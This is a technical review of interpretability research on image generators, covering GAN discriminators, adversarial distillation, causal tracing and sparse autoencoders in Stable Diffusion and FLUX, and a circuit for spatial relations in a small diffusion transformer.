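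Even a saved discriminator may not contain the cause of a generator's feature. Suppose that, halfway through training on images of kitchens, a discriminator unit detects shiny tables without reflections, and the generator learns to draw the reflections. Missing reflections then no longer distinguish generated kitchens from real ones, so later updates may repurpose the unit. If they do, examining the final discriminator won't reveal why the generator learned to draw reflections.

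### What discriminators detect

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues studied units only in the generator. Their reason was that the generator has to represent all the information needed to produce realistic scenes, while the discriminator learns only the difference between real and generated images.

Earlier evidence suggests that telling real images from generated ones can require a discriminator to recognise objects. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a GAN on three million photographs of bedrooms and visualised six units from the discriminator's last convolutional layer. Some responded to beds or windows, whereas units with random weights responded to nothing recognisable. The beds were not labelled in the training data, but presumably the discriminator had to detect them in order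 to identify badly drawn ones.

Discriminator features also helped with other tasks. Radford and colleagues trained a GAN on ImageNet, then trained a simple classifier on its discriminator's activations. The classifier reached 82.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset the GAN had not trained on. On photographs of house numbers, with only 1,000 labels, the same approach had an error rate of 22.5%, compared with 28.9% for a network of the same design trained directly on the labels. These results show that the discriminator contains object information, but they don't show that its real-or-fake score depends on that information. Testing that would require ablating the bed units and checking which scores change.

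How much information a discriminator represents depends on how long it has been trained and what other tasks it is trained to do. After Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary GAN for a million steps, a classifier using features from the discriminator's best layer reached only 8.3% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. When they also trained the discriminator to predict how far an image had been rotated, the accuracy was 38.3%.

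*Is Discriminator a Good Feature Extractor?* (Mao, Tan and colleagues, 2019) offers a theory of why a discriminator can learn features that separate beds from windows but doesn't have to. The discriminator's last layer turns its features into a single score. If there are 512 features, the score depends on only one direction in the feature space, so real images can differ along the other 511 without affecting it. The theory assumes that both networks reach their best state at every step, and it implies that a successful discriminator gives every real image the same score.

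In *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*, Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024) used the public discriminator of StyleGAN3, a successor to StyleGAN2, to score the face photographs it had been trained on. Scores rose steadily with brightness and redness. Human raters labelled none of the top 100 faces as Black, while Black faces were the largest group among the bottom 100. On a separate set of photographs, men with long hair scored lower than men with short hair, and Black men with long hair scored lowest of all.

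The researchers called this behaviour pathological because the highest-scoring colours, including pink hair, are rare in the training photographs. But the formula for the best discriminator allows rare features to score highly. If 0.2% of real faces and only 0.05% of generated faces have pink hair, the best score for pink hair, considered alone, is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05), or 0.8. Similarly, low scores for dark images could mean that the generator was making too many of them at that point. Grissom and colleagues also argue that a biased discriminator makes the generator biased. The scores push the generator towards brighter faces, but whether that creates a bias or corrects one depends on what the generator was already producing. The researchers scored only photographs, so their results can't settle this, but measuring the brightness and hair colour of generated faces would help.

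The studies of discriminators describe single features and scores, but none traces a path from pixels to the final score. Bau and colleagues give a fair reason for studying how a finished generator produces images, but that reason doesn't imply that discriminators lack interpretable features.

### A deepfake detector trained separately

A deepfake detector does the same job as a discriminator, but no generator learns from it, and the fake images it has to detect come from a fixed collection. *The Deepfake Detective* (Sahoo and Junkin, December 2025) applied sparse autoencoders to one such detector, based on the image encoder of the two-billion-parameter model Qwen2-VL-2B, using 250 real and 250 fake faces. Most sparse autoencoders have more features than the layer they describe has activations, but these had about an eighth as many, so they compressed the layer as well as separating its contents.

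To find out what the features respond to, the researchers added four kinds of defect (warped geometry, inconsistent lighting, blurred edges and mismatched colour) to ten faces at eight strengths. Only a few hundred of the 16,384 features correlated above 0.5 with the strength of a defect. Individual neurons in the first layer studied barely tracked the defects, while many in the later middle layers tracked warping and blur. These neurons also responded to defects added to real photographs, which suggests that they detect the defects themselves rather than a general property of fakes.

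Sahoo and Junkin also intervened on each layer and measured how much the detector's output changed. The earliest layers scored highest, at about 50, compared with about 13 for the last block. This seems to conflict with the finding that the first layer hardly tracks the defects. One likely explanation is that a disturbance at the start passes through every later layer, so it can change the output a lot even if the first layer only detects edges.

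In another test, amplifying selected features raised the detector's accuracy and reversing them lowered it. This is causal evidence that the features affect the detector's answer, although a rise is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect training accuracy the researchers also report. They traced no connections between features in different layers, so the study does not identify a circuit. It also provides no evidence about any generator, because the fakes existed before the detector did and the researchers had made the defects themselves.

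### Changing the discriminator

An experiment on how the discriminator affects the generator has to change the discriminator during training and then examine the generator. The closest example in *GAN Dissection* is a comparison of Progressive GANs trained in different ways. In one version, the discriminator also received a statistic on how much the images in a batch differ from each other. This statistic makes it obvious when the generator keeps producing similar images, which a discriminator can't detect directly if it scores images one at a time.

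Bau and colleagues labelled units in the fourth layer of each generator by the objects they matched. With the batch statistic, the number of types of objects, parts and materials that matched units rose by more than 40%. Also rescaling the activations at each position raised the number of matching units by 19%. The two percentages aren't comparable, because the first is for types of concept and the second is for units.

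The first result shows that the discriminator's input can affect the generator's internal organisation as well as the quality of its pictures. The evidence is causal, because the researchers compared generators that differed in what the discriminator received. But it comes from a single comparison, and two training runs can differ by chance. The images also became more realistic, so the segmentation model may simply have recognised more objects in them. And the result doesn't show which discriminator features led to which generator units.

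Other changes to the discriminator also had large effects. Metz and colleagues trained GANs on images that each showed three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 possible combinations. With ordinary training, the generators produced an average of 628 combinations when the discriminator was half the generator's size, but only 31 when it was a quarter of the size. Metz and colleagues measured the variety of the output and did not examine the generators' units.

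*InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) gave the generator a few extra inputs, called codes, and added a final layer on top of the discriminator's convolutional layers to recover the codes from the image. The generator was also trained to make the codes easy to recover. On handwritten digits, one code came to control which digit appeared, another its slant and a third its width. Changing such a code in an ordinary GAN had no clear meaning. The information that the discriminator must recover from an image can therefore determine what the generator's inputs control, although *InfoGAN* also changed the generator's objective.

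### Following both networks through training

A researcher could look for links between particular features in the two networks by saving checkpoints of both every few thousand training steps and labeling the units in each. If discriminator units that detect windows repeatedly appeared just before generator units that produce them, the first might have caused the second. The order alone wouldn't show this, because both could depend on how common windows are in the training photographs.

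The causal test would start from a saved generator and discriminator. The researcher would make two copies of the pair, ablate the window units in one discriminator and an equal number of random units in the other, and continue training both generators. If only the first generator is slow to learn windows, the window units helped it learn them. The discriminators would have to stay fixed, since otherwise they could rebuild the lost units. The test would also have to be short, because a generator can quickly learn to exploit a fixed discriminator.

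With checkpoints of both networks, an experimenter could also rerun the forward pass they shared during training. At any saved step, the experimenter could use path patching to follow a signal from a generator unit, through the pixels, to a discriminator unit and the discriminator's score. A circuit spanning both networks would explain what one update rewards, but explaining a finished feature would take many such circuits.

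Similar work has begun on language models. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses a fixed sparse autoencoder to track features through training, and observes that researchers have rarely used sparse autoencoders this way. A fixed set of features makes different checkpoints comparable but can miss features that first appear later in training. This would be a serious problem for a discriminator, whose task changes with every update of the generator.

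### Adversarial losses in current image models

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs as general image generators, but many current systems still train against a discriminator at some stage. One place is the decoder that turns a compressed picture into pixels. *Accelerating Diffusion Decoders via Multi-Scale Sampling and One-Step Distillation* (2026) trains such a decoder with the loss

$$\lambda_{\text{rec}}L_{\text{rec}}+\lambda_{\text{perc}}L_{\text{perc}}+\lambda_{\text{adv}}L_{\text{adv}},\qquad L_{\text{adv}}=-\log D(\hat x),$$

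where $\hat x$ is the decoded image. The first two terms penalise differences from the original, in pixels and in a learned measure of appearance, and the third rewards images that the discriminator scores as real. Some of the fine texture in a diffusion model's pictures may thus come from a network that trained partly like a GAN. A circuit traced only in the denoising network would leave it out.

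Adversarial losses are also common in distillation, which trains a fast "student" model to reproduce the results of a slower "teacher". *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2023) introduced the method behind SDXL Turbo, a version of the diffusion model SDXL that needs one to four denoising steps where SDXL normally takes about 50. The student starts from SDXL's weights and minimises

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta,\phi)+\lambda L_{\text{distill}}(\theta,\psi),$$

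where $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ are the weights of the student, the discriminator and the teacher. The second term draws the student's images towards what the teacher would produce. Without an adversarial term, *NitroFusion* (2024) explains, students that make images in so few steps often produce blurry ones.

*Structure-Semantic Co-optimized Latent Diffusion Model for Fast Visual Anagram Synthesis* (2026) describes SDXL Turbo's discriminator as DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder whose weights stay fixed, plus small trainable "heads" that read from several of its layers. Because the encoder doesn't change, a circuit found in it remains valid throughout the student's training, and anyone can still download the encoder afterwards. The heads do change, so a researcher would need to save them to know which DINOv2 features influenced the discriminator's output at a given step. Training the heads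 can still cause problems, and *NitroFusion* warns that a discriminator that learns too fast becomes overconfident and gives the generator little useful feedback.

Later methods use other fixed networks. *Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2024), which produced SD3-Turbo, replaces DINOv2 with a pretrained diffusion model and adds noise to the images before the discriminator receives them. The diffusion model's features respond more to overall layout when the noise is high and more to local detail when it is low. Comparing two students whose training differed only in this noise level could show whether a discriminator that responds more to layout produces different circuits in the student than one that responds more to texture.

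This approach is now widespread. According to *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), the developers of FLUX Schnell, a popular fast model, say they used the latent version of the method but haven't disclosed the full recipe. *Mage-Flow* (2026) distils its four-step models with a discriminator that works on fixed DINOv2 and CLIP features, and *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) uses adversarial learning to cut eight steps to two. *NitroFusion2* (2026) still uses the logarithmic objective from 2014, with a fixed diffusion model as most of the discriminator. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) reports that adversarial training has also spread to one-step video generators and to models that sharpen low-resolution images.

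Some of these systems train the discriminator without photographs. *ROAD* (2026) notes that the latent method uses the teacher's images as its real examples. The optimal discriminator score is then $p_{\text{teacher}}/(p_{\text{teacher}}+p_{\text{student}})$, and the discriminator learns how the student differs from the teacher. The latent method also uses only the adversarial loss, while SDXL Turbo adds a distillation term. A new feature would therefore be easier to attribute to the discriminator in the latent method's student than in SDXL Turbo.

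SDXL is the natural model to compare with SDXL Turbo. Features found in both probably come from ordinary diffusion training, while features found only in SDXL Turbo must have arisen during distillation. Researchers have already extracted sparse features from SDXL Turbo, which provides one side of the comparison.

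## Causal tracing and sparse features in Stable Diffusion

A text-to-image model turns a phrase such as "in the style of Van Gogh" into brushstrokes. Researchers have borrowed causal tracing and sparse autoencoders from work on language models to find out where in the model this happens. Most of these studies concern Stable Diffusion and two later models, SDXL and SDXL Turbo.

In Stable Diffusion, a CLIP text encoder turns each token of the prompt into a vector. A U-Net then removes noise from a compressed version of the image step by step, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. The U-Net is a convolutional network that shrinks its activation maps along a downward path and enlarges them along an upward path. It also has self-attention layers, which move information between image positions, and cross-attention layers, which bring in information from the text.

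The U-Net usually runs twice in each step, once with the prompt and once without it. The system then exaggerates the difference between the two noise estimates:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}+\alpha\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}-\epsilon_{\text{empty}}).$$

This technique, called classifier-free guidance, makes pictures follow their prompts more closely. It also complicates experiments, because a change $\delta$ in the first estimate alone changes the result by $(1+\alpha)\delta$, while the same change in both estimates changes it by only $\delta$.

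### Restoring one layer at a time

In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) adapted the tracing method of Meng and colleagues to images. They added random noise to the embedding of the important words, such as "Van Gogh", so that the style disappeared. They then copied one layer's activations from the clean run into the noisy one at every denoising step, and counted the layer as causal if the style came back.

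The researchers tested the U-Net's 70 layers and the text encoder's 12 blocks. The captions covered objects (24 objects in seven places), styles and colours (560 captions each) and animals performing actions. They did not focus on viewpoint or counting because the unmodified model often got these wrong, leaving no correct behaviour to restore. They used CLIP to score how well each image matched the original caption. To set the score above which a layer counted as causal, they used human judgements of restored images for ten prompts per attribute.

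Many layers in the U-Net could restore the missing attribute, especially in the upward path, and these layers differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions, and a cross-attention layer in the middle restored only actions. Meng and colleagues had reported a different result for language models, where facts depended mainly on a few neighbouring feed-forward layers.

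Repeated denoising may explain part of the spread. After the first step, the clean run's partly denoised image differs from the corrupted run's, and it soon contains a recognisable dog. Copying a layer's activations at every step can carry that dog into the corrupted run, even if the layer plays no part in processing the word "dog". Some layers could also restore the image when the whole prompt was corrupted, which fits this explanation. Copying activations only in the first step, when both runs still have the same noisy image, would be a stricter test.

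Most cross-attention layers recovered nothing when restored individually, even though the prompt enters the U-Net only through cross-attention. But when one layer is restored, all the others still receive the corrupted prompt, so this result doesn't show that cross-attention is unimportant.

The text encoder gave a much simpler result. Only one activation restored the image, and it was the same one for all four attributes: the output of the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject. Basu and colleagues then edited that layer's output matrix $W$ so that one phrase would produce the output of another. They minimised

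$$\sum_i\|Wk_i-v_i\|^2+\lambda\|W-W_0\|^2,$$

where $k_i$ is the input for the old phrase, $v_i$ is the output for the new one and $W_0$ holds the original weights. This resembles the rule rewriting in GANs, except that the penalty treats all changes to the weights alike instead of protecting the most common inputs. The edit takes less than a second. After an edit to change the president of the United States from Donald Trump to Joe Biden, the images' CLIP score for the old answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score for the new one rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

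### Giving a few layers a different prompt

Causal tracing worked less well on other models. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) again found a single causal state in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1. They found none in SDXL, which combines two text encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses the language model T5. Only about 5% of the layers in SDXL's U-Net were causal, and DeepFloyd's U-Net had no strongly causal layer.

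Their alternative, LocoGen, changes the text that a few cross-attention layers receive instead of editing activations directly. Most layers might get "a house in the style of Van Gogh", while two neighbouring layers get "a house in the style of a painting". If the Van Gogh style disappears, those two layers control it. The method tries only neighbouring layers, which keeps the search short. SDXL has 70 cross-attention layers, so there are 68 groups of three neighbours but 54,740 groups of any three.

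Two to five neighbouring layers were enough to control an attribute. The table gives the first layer of each group. "Facts" are prompts such as "the British monarch", where the researchers tried to change who appears.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| OpenJourney | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| SDXL | 45 | 15 | 45 |

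Five people compared 132 pairs of images and confirmed the intended change in 92.6% of cases. In DeepFloyd, the controlling layers depended on the prompt. Layers from the sixth on controlled the output for prompts about the British monarch, and layers from the twelfth on controlled it for prompts about the US president.

Basu and colleagues concluded from OpenJourney that the positions depend more on a model's architecture than on its training data. However, OpenJourney is fine-tuned, so it inherited most of its weights as well as its architecture. Comparing two models with the same architecture, trained separately from random weights, would provide better evidence.

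Causal tracing restores one layer at a time, while LocoGen disrupts a few, which is why they can seem to disagree about cross-attention. If a style needs several cross-attention layers at once, only LocoGen will detect them, because restoring any one of them isn't enough to recover the style. LocoGen therefore shows where the relevant words enter the U-Net, but not how later layers turn them into brushstrokes.

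### What a successful edit can prove

Both studies also edited the models at the locations they identified, but successful edits do not prove that the locations are right. Hase and colleagues point out that such an edit alone does not show whether edits work better where the evidence of localisation is stronger, whether changing the behaviour requires editing that component, or whether another component would have been a better choice.

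A control in the 2023 study partly addresses this objection. Basu and colleagues made the same edit in the text encoder's other 11 self-attention layers, and none of those edits worked. This is more informative than the result for GPT-J, where edits succeeded in almost every layer. But the first layer could be the best place to edit because it comes first. Later tokens in this encoder copy information from earlier ones, so by the second layer, traces of "Van Gogh" may already have spread to tokens that the edit doesn't reach.

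The follow-up weakens the case that Stable Diffusion stores styles only in the text encoder. Its editing method, LocoEdit, changes the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers that LocoGen finds, and it also removed artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Style information must pass through the text encoder and then through cross-attention, and an edit can apparently block it in either place. Editing only the layers LocoGen finds worked better than editing all the cross-attention layers, which supports the claim that those layers matter most within the U-Net.

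Edits can also fail when they target the right layers. Basu and colleagues used LocoGen to find the controlling layers in DeepFloyd, but editing those layers with LocoEdit did not work. They attribute this to the T5 text encoder, in which tokens can also receive information from later tokens. Words after the subject therefore carry part of its meaning, but LocoEdit changes only the response to the subject's last token.

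### Sparse features in SDXL Turbo

Finding a layer that controls style explains little about any particular style, because the same layer controls all of them. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) looked for smaller components in SDXL Turbo. They ablated each of the 11 transformer blocks with cross-attention in its U-Net and chose the four with the largest visible effect on the image.

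They trained sparse autoencoders on what each block adds to its input, using images generated in a single step from 1.5 million captions. Each image has 16×16 positions, which gave 384 million training examples per block. Their best autoencoders had 5,120 features, with at most 160 active at any position.

To check whether the features were specific, the researchers took ten images that strongly activated a feature and used CLIP to measure how similar the images were. The table compares the averages for features and for single neurons. For comparison, random images scored 0.57 and images from the same prompt scored 0.89.

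| Block | Apparent role | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Composition | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| mid.0 | Unclear | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| up.0.0 | Local detail | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| up.0.1 | Colour, texture and style | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Changing the features also changed the picture. For example, adding a multiple of a feature's direction at chosen positions could put tiger fur on a pirate's face. For the composition block, GPT-4o labeled each feature, and the researchers then turned on single features with an empty prompt. The images this produced matched the labels almost as well as images that naturally activated the features, with a CLIP score of 0.19 compared with 0.21. Features in up.0.1 acted locally. Strongly suppressing one changed the area where it was active nearly five times as much as the rest of the image, compared with only 1.3 times for the composition block.

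A larger test resembled activation patching. Surkov and colleagues generated two images from the same noise, with prompts that differed in one respect, such as a pig and a bunny. They ranked features by how much more active they were in the pig's run, added the top ones to the bunny's run, and subtracted features typical of the bunny. A good transfer should make the bunny image match the pig prompt while changing the image as little as possible. In eight of nine edit categories, features gave a better trade-off than neurons or than moving the block's whole activation. The exception was deleting objects, where the object sometimes moved elsewhere. Moving the whole activation was still competitive, so the main advantage of features was finer control.

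The researchers rarely selected features from the composition block in this test, although ablating that block changes the entire image. This may be because two images with the same noise and nearly the same prompt already share most of their composition, so composition features would seldom differ enough to rank highly.

The autoencoders also worked on the original SDXL without retraining, explaining a large share of its activations throughout 20 denoising steps. This suggests that many of SDXL Turbo's features existed before it was trained against a discriminator. SDXL uses guidance, which combines a run with the prompt and a run without it. Adding a feature in both runs had little effect, as the guidance formula predicts. Adding it in the run with the prompt and subtracting it in the other worked best.

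### When concepts appear

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) studied how features change over 50 denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained separate autoencoders for three blocks at the beginning, middle and end of the process, using 200,000 captions. They automatically labelled each feature with the objects that appeared in the finished images at the locations where it was active.

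These labels make it possible to predict an image's layout from its activations. During the first step, before the U-Net had finished its first estimate, the active features indicated roughly where the men and palm trees in one image would be. At that point, the model's own prediction of the final image contained nothing recognisable.

This prediction is only correlational, so Tinaz and colleagues also intervened. To confine apples to one quarter of a picture, they added the directions of apple features there and subtracted them everywhere else. To change the style, they added a style feature at every position. Interventions early in generation could control the layout, those in the middle changed the style but not the layout, and those at the end changed only small details of texture. In SDXL Turbo, which can produce an image in one step, Surkov and colleagues found a similar order across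 the network's blocks, from composition to texture and style.

### Removing concepts

If a feature contributes to a style, suppressing it should make the style disappear. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) used this idea to stop diffusion models from producing chosen concepts. They trained one autoencoder on activations from all denoising steps, found the features associated with a concept, and suppressed them during image generation. The method achieved the best results at the time on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for removing concepts, and slowed generation by about 10%. It also removed some concepts missing from the autoencoder's training data, but less accurately.

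Success on such a benchmark is causal evidence that the features help produce the concept. But *SAEmnesia* (2025) criticises *SAeUron* because it may spread a single concept over several features, and trains its own autoencoder with concept labels to avoid this. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) also uses concept labels, but it keeps each concept spread over several features and trains different concepts to have different patterns. Labels may make removal easier, but they weaken the evidence about the diffusion model. If the training objective rewards separate features for cats and dogs, finding them doesn't show that the diffusion model separates cats and dogs in the same way.

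### From features to a circuit

A list of features leaves out the connections between them, which are the edges of a circuit. Surkov and colleagues suggested that down.2.1 decides the composition, that up.0.0 adds details based on that composition and on mid.0, and that up.0.1 then fills in colour and texture. Testing this as a circuit would require suppressing a particular composition feature, seeing which detail features change, and then blocking only the connection between them. They did not run this test, and they called for methods that connect components and denoising steps.

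Tinaz and colleagues used different autoencoders for different steps, so a feature from the first step has no fixed counterpart in the middle of the process. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) train one autoencoder across all steps. Neighbouring steps are so similar that most features learned from the raw activations would only describe what carries over from one step to the next. The researchers therefore use a linear model to predict each step's activations from the previous step's, and train the autoencoder on the initial activations and the prediction errors. Each feature then describes a course through the whole process and indicates when something new enters. This tracks a feature over time, but it doesn't show how one feature causes another.

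### Feature-to-feature graphs in FLUX

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traces the most detailed links between features, using a diffusion transformer rather than a U-Net. The model, FLUX Schnell, makes images in four steps. Its first 19 blocks keep text and image tokens in separate streams, which exchange information through joint attention and then pass through separate feed-forward layers.

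Those feed-forward layers are the obstacle for sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder describes the activations at one point, but the effect of a feature on the far side of a feed-forward layer depends on everything else that is active there. Mazur and colleagues therefore trained transcoders, which use sparse features to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input:

$$\text{FF}(x)\approx b+\sum_i z_i(x)\,d_i.$$

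Here $z_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $d_i$ is the direction it adds to the output. In total, 32 transcoders were trained, one for each of the two streams in each of 16 blocks, with 49,152 features per transcoder. In a comparison at three blocks, transcoders were about as accurate as autoencoders with the same number of active features.

For one prompt and one denoising step, the researchers then hold the attention weights and the scaling of activations fixed. What remains between the features is linear, so the contribution of feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ is simply

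$$A_{i\to j}=z_i\,(u_j\cdot d_i),$$

where $u_j$ is the direction that feature $j$ responds to, traced back through the fixed layers. These contributions, together with those of the original inputs and the transcoders' errors, add up exactly to the input of feature $j$, apart from a constant.

For example, when given the prompt "a white stop sign", the model usually draws a red one. A feature in the image stream is active on red areas. Text features associated with stop signs contribute positively to it, and features for "white" contribute negatively. With invented numbers, a stop-sign feature with an activation of 6 and a weight of 0.5 adds 3, while a "white" feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of −0.5 subtracts 2. The total is +1, so the sign turns red.

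For a target in the image stream, the median complete graph had about 10,000 nodes. Merging the same feature at different positions and removing weak nodes reduced this to about 310 nodes and 16,000 edges. The researchers inspected 50 to 100 nodes in each graph and grouped similar features by hand.

### Testing the graphs

Mazur and colleagues checked 86 graphs against the original model. For each graph, they ablated 30 influential features one at a time, measured how the other 29 changed, and compared the ranking of these effects with the ranking the graph predicted. The rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, averaged 0.68 for targets in the image stream and 0.55 for targets in the text stream. Individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. A similar test on a language model had given 0.72.

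The researchers did not ablate everything outside a graph, so these figures are not faithfulness scores. They calculated how much of the target's input each graph explains. Features accounted for 84% in the text stream but only 46% in the image stream, where errors accounted for another 30%. The graphs therefore explain how the model processes words better than how it draws the picture.

The researchers also used the stop-sign graph to choose an edit. Suppressing only the red feature often left the object red, so they suppressed three of its text sources as well. To test whether the graph helped, they compared these sources with sets of three features chosen in other ways. The table gives percentages for eight prompts with 30 images each. A person who did not know which method had produced each image labelled them.

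| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Plus the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Plus three that differ most from a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Plus three often active together with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Plus three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The difference in requested colour between the last two rows was not statistically significant. The graph's features destroyed fewer objects, but this gap shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 percentage points when a vision-language model did the labelling. The graph had a clearer advantage on two other models, FLUX Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The interventions were also extreme, multiplying each activation by −80. This surely produces off-distribution activations and may explain some of the destroyed objects.

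Negative edges led to a more surprising prediction. In the graph of a cat feature, a text feature active on the word "dog" had negative edges, which suggested that it kept cats out of pictures of dogs. On prompts for dogs, reversing this feature alone never produced a cat, and suppressing the dog features alone produced one in 1 of 36 images. Doing both produced a cat in 13 of 36. The intervention strengths differed between these conditions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the negative edges, but it would have been hard to think of this combination from a list of active features.

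One feature in layer 12 is active on reflections in water or mirrors. In its graph, the largest source by far is a similar feature in layer 11. The researchers tested this link by suppressing each feature. Suppressing the layer 12 feature made the reflection fade in 48 images, but the surface stayed intact in only 18 of them. Suppressing the layer 11 feature made the reflection fade in 44 images, and the surface stayed intact in 38. Suppressing two other layer 11 features, with about 1% of the main source's contribution, had no visible effect in any of 85 images.

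The graphs also changed during denoising. On average, text sources supplied 90% of the total contribution in the first step and 5% in the fourth. Suppressing the text features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of images, but suppressing them in the last two never did. FLUX Dev, which has the same architecture but has not been distilled into a four-step model, showed nearly the same shift, so distillation probably didn't cause it.

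These examples come from an exploratory search. Mazur and colleagues looked at about 2,000 features, built around 150 graphs, and kept the 86 that suggested a testable hypothesis, so the graphs are not a random sample. Each graph explains one feature at one position and step, and none includes the 38 blocks that follow the two-stream part of FLUX. Because the method holds attention weights fixed, a graph can show that information about a stop sign reached a patch of the image, but not why the attention heads sent it to that patch.

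## A circuit for spatial relations in a small diffusion transformer

To draw "red square above blue circle", a model must send information about "square" to one part of the picture and information about "circle" to another. Large models often fail at this. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that on GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts, FLUX Schnell draws a single requested object 99.5% of the time but puts two objects in the requested arrangement only 31.6% of the time. The newer FLUX.2 Klein reaches 62.4%. *Everything in Its Place* (2026), which tests models on long, detailed prompts, also identifies spatial reasoning as the models' main bottleneck.

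The feature graphs of Mazur and colleagues do not show how attention heads determine where an object goes. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) explain this in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, using small models they trained for the purpose. They traced a path from a relation word through two attention heads to the drawn shape, and tested both heads and the connection between them.

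### Two shapes on a grey background

The training set has 10,000 images, each 128 pixels wide. Each image shows two different shapes, chosen from circles, triangles and squares, on a grey background. One shape is red and the other blue. A caption gives the position of the first shape relative to the second, using one of eight relations: left, right, above, below and the four diagonals. If the shapes overlap, the caption indicates which is in front. The wording varies, so "above" may become "higher than", and each colour word is missing half the time.

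The models follow the design of PixArt, an openly available diffusion transformer with cross-attention. An autoencoder compresses each image, and the transformer works on an 8×8 grid of image tokens. The largest model has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Wang and colleagues trained it with three kinds of text input:

- T5, a pretrained language model in which every word's embedding can absorb information from the whole sentence.
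- Random embeddings, where each word has a fixed list of 4,096 random numbers, plus a code for its position in the sentence.
- The same random embeddings without the position code.

Random embeddings contain no information about language. The embedding for "above" is no closer to the one for "higher" than to the one for "circle", and each word's embedding stays the same whatever the other words are. If a model with this input learns to arrange objects, the transformer must be combining the words itself.

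A program finds the shapes in each generated image and compares their centres. The main relation score is lenient. For "above", the first shape's centre must be more than eight pixels higher than the second's, but it can also be off to one side. Over 264 prompts, the largest model scored 84% with random embeddings and 81% with T5. Without the position code it scored only 21%, because "red square above blue circle" and "blue circle above red square" then contain the same information. Guessing both which colour belongs to which shape and which object should be on top would be right a quarter of the time.

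With either T5 or position-coded random embeddings, the models learned colours first, then shapes, then which colour belongs to which shape, and spatial relations last. With random embeddings, a six-layer model with six heads per layer was nearly as accurate as the largest model, but a three-layer model got only 9% of relations right.

### Sorting attention by type of word

The researchers generated 49 images per prompt in 14 denoising steps each, so the 144 heads of the largest model produced almost 100,000 attention maps per prompt, and more than ten million across all prompts. Averaging the maps directly would be useless because the square is in a different place in every image.

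Wang and colleagues therefore grouped the attention by what each token stands for. They located the shapes in each finished image and marked the image tokens that each shape covers. They also sorted the words into types, such as shape words and relation words. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$, the score for one pairing of object and word type is

$$S_{\ell,h}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i,j}M_i\,N_j\,A^{(t)}_{\ell,h}(i,j).$$

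Here $A^{(t)}_{\ell,h}(i,j)$ is the attention weight from image token $i$ to text token $j$ at step $t$, $M_i$ is how much of token $i$ the object covers, and $N_j$ is 1 for words of the chosen type and 0 for the rest. This gives one number per head, and the numbers fit in a 12×12 grid that is readable at a glance. Averaging over steps can hide a head that is active only briefly, but the researchers found that attention mostly changed smoothly from step to step.

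The score takes the object's location from the finished image, so it can link attention in the first step to a square that doesn't exist yet. In the model with random embeddings, L2H8 (layer 2, head 8, counting from zero) dominated the attention from the first object's tokens to the relation word. A few heads shared this role for the second object. Another head, L4H3, linked each object's tokens to the word for that object's shape, wherever the object was and whichever shape came first in the prompt.

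L2H8 was active from the first step, before any picture had formed, while L4H3 was active mainly from step 4 to step 8. The model's prediction of the final image first showed two clear objects at about steps 4 to 6.

### From "above" to a square

At the first step the image tokens contain only noise and a fixed code for their position in the grid. If L2H8 points the first object to the right place that early, its queries must depend on the position code. Let $p_s$ be the code for position $s$, $e_r$ the embedding of relation word $r$, and $\phi$ a small learned network that converts text embeddings before they reach the attention layers. The match between position and word is

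$$a_{s,r}=\frac{(W_Q\,p_s)\cdot(W_K\,\phi(e_r))}{\sqrt d},$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key weights and $d$ is the length of the query. Everything on the right is fixed once training ends, so the researchers could calculate the match for every position without generating an image. For "above", the values formed a smooth gradient from high at the top of the grid to low at the bottom. The other relations gave gradients in their own directions. In the attention maps of generated images, the pattern for "below and to the right" was the sum of those for "below" and "right".

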